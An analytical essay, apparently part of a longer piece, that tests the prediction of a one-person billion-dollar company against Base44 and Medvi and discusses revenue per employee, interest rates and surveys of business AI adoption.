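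To earn $100 million a year at $20 a month per customer, a founder would need about 417,000 subscribers. If one in a hundred wrote to her each month, she would get about 139 messages a day. If agents settled 95% of them, she could answer the remaining seven herself, but at 80% she would have 28 a day to answer on top of her other work.

A strict version of the prediction might run:

> On 31 December 2026, there will be a company with at least $100 million in annual revenue whose founder is its only worker. In the preceding twelve months, a buyer or an independent investor will have paid a price that values the company at $1 billion or more. Individual contractors count as workers, but companies that sell the same service to many customers do not.

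The last sentence is the hardest to defend, because it lets a founder move nearly all of the work to suppliers and still count as working alone. But no company could qualify without it, since they all use somebody else's payment system and servers.

### Base44 and Medvi

Maor Shlomo started Base44, which lets people build an app by describing it, on his own. About six months later, in June 2025, the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million up front and promised more if the business did well. The upfront payment was 3.6 doublings short of a billion dollars, and Base44 had eight employees by the time of the sale.

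Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, came much closer. According to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Matthew Gallagher started the company in September 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. His only employee is his brother Elliot. Medvi had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million in 2025, and the New York Times checked the accounts. Gallagher expected sales of $1.8 billion in 2026. Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day at the time of the article, or about $1.1 billion a year, so his forecast relied on substantial further growth.

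| Test | Base44, when sold | Medvi, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the founder | No, eight employees | No, two people |
| One employee besides the founder | No | Yes |
| No individual contractors | – | No, two contract engineers |
| $100 million in annual revenue | No | Yes |
| A price that implies $1 billion | No, about $80 million | No official valuation |

At 15 times profit, Medvi would be worth just under $1 billion on its 2025 results. Ten times revenue would give $4 billion, which is far too high because that multiple suits software companies, which spend almost nothing to serve another customer. Medvi keeps about 16 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and spends most of the rest on marketing and on fees to the companies that do the medical work. If sales did reach $1.8 billion at the same margin, profit would be about $290 million, and a buyer willing to accept Medvi's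 legal risks would value it above $1 billion even at four times profit.

Medvi is a better example of Coase's argument than of agents replacing a workforce. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Gallagher also came to rely on a law firm, an accounting firm and media agencies, partly in place of AI tools he had used at first. His chatbot invented prices, and it forwarded customers who asked for a person to his own phone, so he got more than 1,000 calls. He eventually handed customer calls to his suppliers' systems as well.

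PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* compares Medvi's two people with the 2,442 employees of its competitor Hims & Hers, which had revenue of $2.4 billion, or about $1 million per employee. At that rate, Medvi's sales would require about 400 people, nearly all of them employed by other companies. The true number could be much lower, because CareValidate and OpenLoop spread their staff over many clients and may use AI themselves. Revenue per employee doesn't show whether AI or a supplier does the work.

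Some of Medvi's growth may also have come from misleading its customers. Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* reports that the company's website showed AI-made pictures of invented patients and that social media accounts with fake doctors promoted it. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration warned Medvi about a site that implied some of its drugs had official approval. Gallagher replied that an outside marketer ran the site and that his company had never received a letter from the agency. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* argues that the case fails as evidence of AI efficiency. That claim is a little too strong because the sales and profits were real, but nobody outside the company can say how much of them it would have made with honest advertising.

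The people Confino interviewed in early 2024 described this kind of company fairly well. Gurevich named online retail as a strong candidate and doubted that the first such company would sell AI. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, expected its head to be a salesperson and said he would put an asterisk next to anyone who got there with contractors. Medvi is roughly an online retailer, Gallagher's strength is marketing, and the company has used contractors.

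### How the prediction stands in December 2026

Neither Base44 nor Medvi meets the strict version. A company could still qualify before the end of the month, or may already have qualified without publishing its accounts. If none has qualified by then, and if Amodei's probability was 70% to 80%, his Brier score will be between 0.49 and 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%.

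When asked about Medvi, Altman wrote in an email that he appeared to have won his bet. Amodei seems to have been stricter. At this year's Code with Claude in May, a month after the New York Times article, he repeated the prediction as something still to come. He said that two-person companies had already passed $1 billion in valuation and, by traeai's account, that solo founders had reached hundreds of millions. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check how many contractors they had or who set their valuations. A solo company worth $250 million in May would have needed to double in value twice in under eight months to reach $1 billion by the end of the year.

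If the forecast of a one-person billion-dollar company fails, that will be weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because a founder with $100 million in revenue can easily afford to hire. She will usually want someone to cover for her when she is ill or to take over the work she likes least. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder as the only worker, long before language models, but it had about 75 employees by the time he sold it for $575 million in 2015. James Currier, an investor quoted by Confino, prefers a three-person company because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. Agents could make very small companies far more productive, and the first of them to reach a billion dollars might still have five employees.

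A forecast of revenue per worker, or of the smallest team to reach $100 million, would be more useful than the one-person question because it would capture progress from fifty people to ten. The one-person question resolves as "no" in both cases. traeai reports that Amodei himself now puts more weight on AI that works inside an organisation of people and multiplies what the whole group can do.

### Solo founders, small teams and new businesses

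One-person companies are common. The US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million businesses without employees in 2022, most of them very small. Among startups whose share registers are kept by the company Carta, the proportion of new companies with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. But solo founders can hire employees, so this isn't a measure of company size. Solo founders made up only about 17% of those who raised venture capital in 2024, which makes a billion-dollar valuation less likely for them.

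The number of new businesses has risen too, but most of the increase came too early for AI to explain it. Applications to start a business in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic is a much more likely cause. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference between 2019 and 2025 to AI will greatly overestimate its effect.

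Some young AI companies earn a lot per employee. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, reportedly had over $200 million in annual revenue in early 2024 with fewer than 100 people, or more than $2 million each. Lovable, a Swedish company that sells a tool for building apps, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July 2025 with about 45 employees, or about $2.2 million each. These companies are famous because they did so well, and small teams that fail get much less attention.

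Fast growth also raises revenue per employee for a while. Suppose a company's revenue grows from $10 million to $160 million in a year while its staff grows from 20 to 80. Revenue per employee rises from $500,000 to $2 million, but part of that gain may disappear once growth slows and hiring catches up. AI companies spend heavily on computing power, which replaces some spending on wages but isn't counted in headcount. The largest AI developers, which get the best agents first, have kept hiring.

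Official figures so far show no economy-wide move towards small companies. Firms with 500 or more workers employed a little over half of the American private workforce in 2021, a larger share than in 2000. But these statistics come out years late, so they can't yet show how the agents of 2025 and 2026 have affected company size.

In the best-known study of companies that adopted AI, Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' investment in AI in the 2010s by how many AI specialists they employed. Companies that invested more had faster growth in sales and employment, mainly because they developed new products, and the gains were concentrated in companies that were already large. This supports the argument that AI favors large companies, but the AI of that period was mostly prediction software that needed specialists and a lot of data. A founder can rent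 an agent for a monthly fee, so the advantage of large companies may be smaller with agents.

### Separating AI from the price of money

Startups had another reason to stay small after 2021. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by mid-2023, and venture investment fell sharply from its peak. Investors who had paid for fast hiring began asking for profits, so startups would probably have hired fewer people even without AI.

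Comparing fields can remove some of this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software startups had 20 employees at their first large funding round in 2021 and 14 in 2026, while startups in a field where AI is of little use went from 20 to 17. If the cost of money affected both fields equally, it explains a fall of 15%. Software startups would then have had 17 employees without AI, so AI could explain at most the drop from 17 to 14, about 18%. The assumption of equal effects is doubtful, because investors have been much keener on AI companies than on others. Easier funding would lead those companies to hire more, so the comparison could also understate how many jobs AI replaced.

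Companies' statements about layoffs are weaker evidence. Pinterest and Block cut thousands of jobs and cited efficiencies from AI. Forrester argues that technology companies often cut staff to fund other investments, including in AI, and that AI takes over the dismissed employees' work much less often. One useful way to check a company's claim is to see whether it produces as much a year later without rehiring or paying contractors to do the same jobs.

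### Did agents change what companies produced in 2025?

Altman's January 2025 prediction is hard to prove wrong. He wrote only that the first agents "may" have this effect, so a single company could be enough to confirm it. The software company whose developers doubled their pull requests is a fair example, though it didn't reach its target until 2026. Medvi, with $401 million in sales, is another, if one counts a company whose suppliers did so much of the work.

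If the prediction meant companies in general, it was too early. Even among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, only 27% were scaling agents in 2025, rising to 40% in 2026, according to McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%.

That 37% is only an indirect measure of output. A company whose profit rose by 1% because of AI counts the same as one whose profit doubled, so the effect could have grown a lot at the companies that already had one without changing the figure. Competition can also make companies pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices, which raises output and leaves profit unchanged. But if agents had materially changed production at most large companies, more of them should have noticed some effect on profit by now.

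The Census Bureau asks a much broader group of American businesses whether they use AI at all. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. That is much lower than McKinsey's figure would suggest, partly because the survey counts a small shop the same as a large manufacturer. The 22% also includes businesses that only use a chatbot to write advertisements, so the share using agents must be lower still. At half a percentage point a month, the share using AI in any form would reach 50% around the end of 2030. Adoption may well speed up, as it usually does in the middle of an S-shaped curve, and any forecast that agents will soon change the typical company's output depends on that happening.
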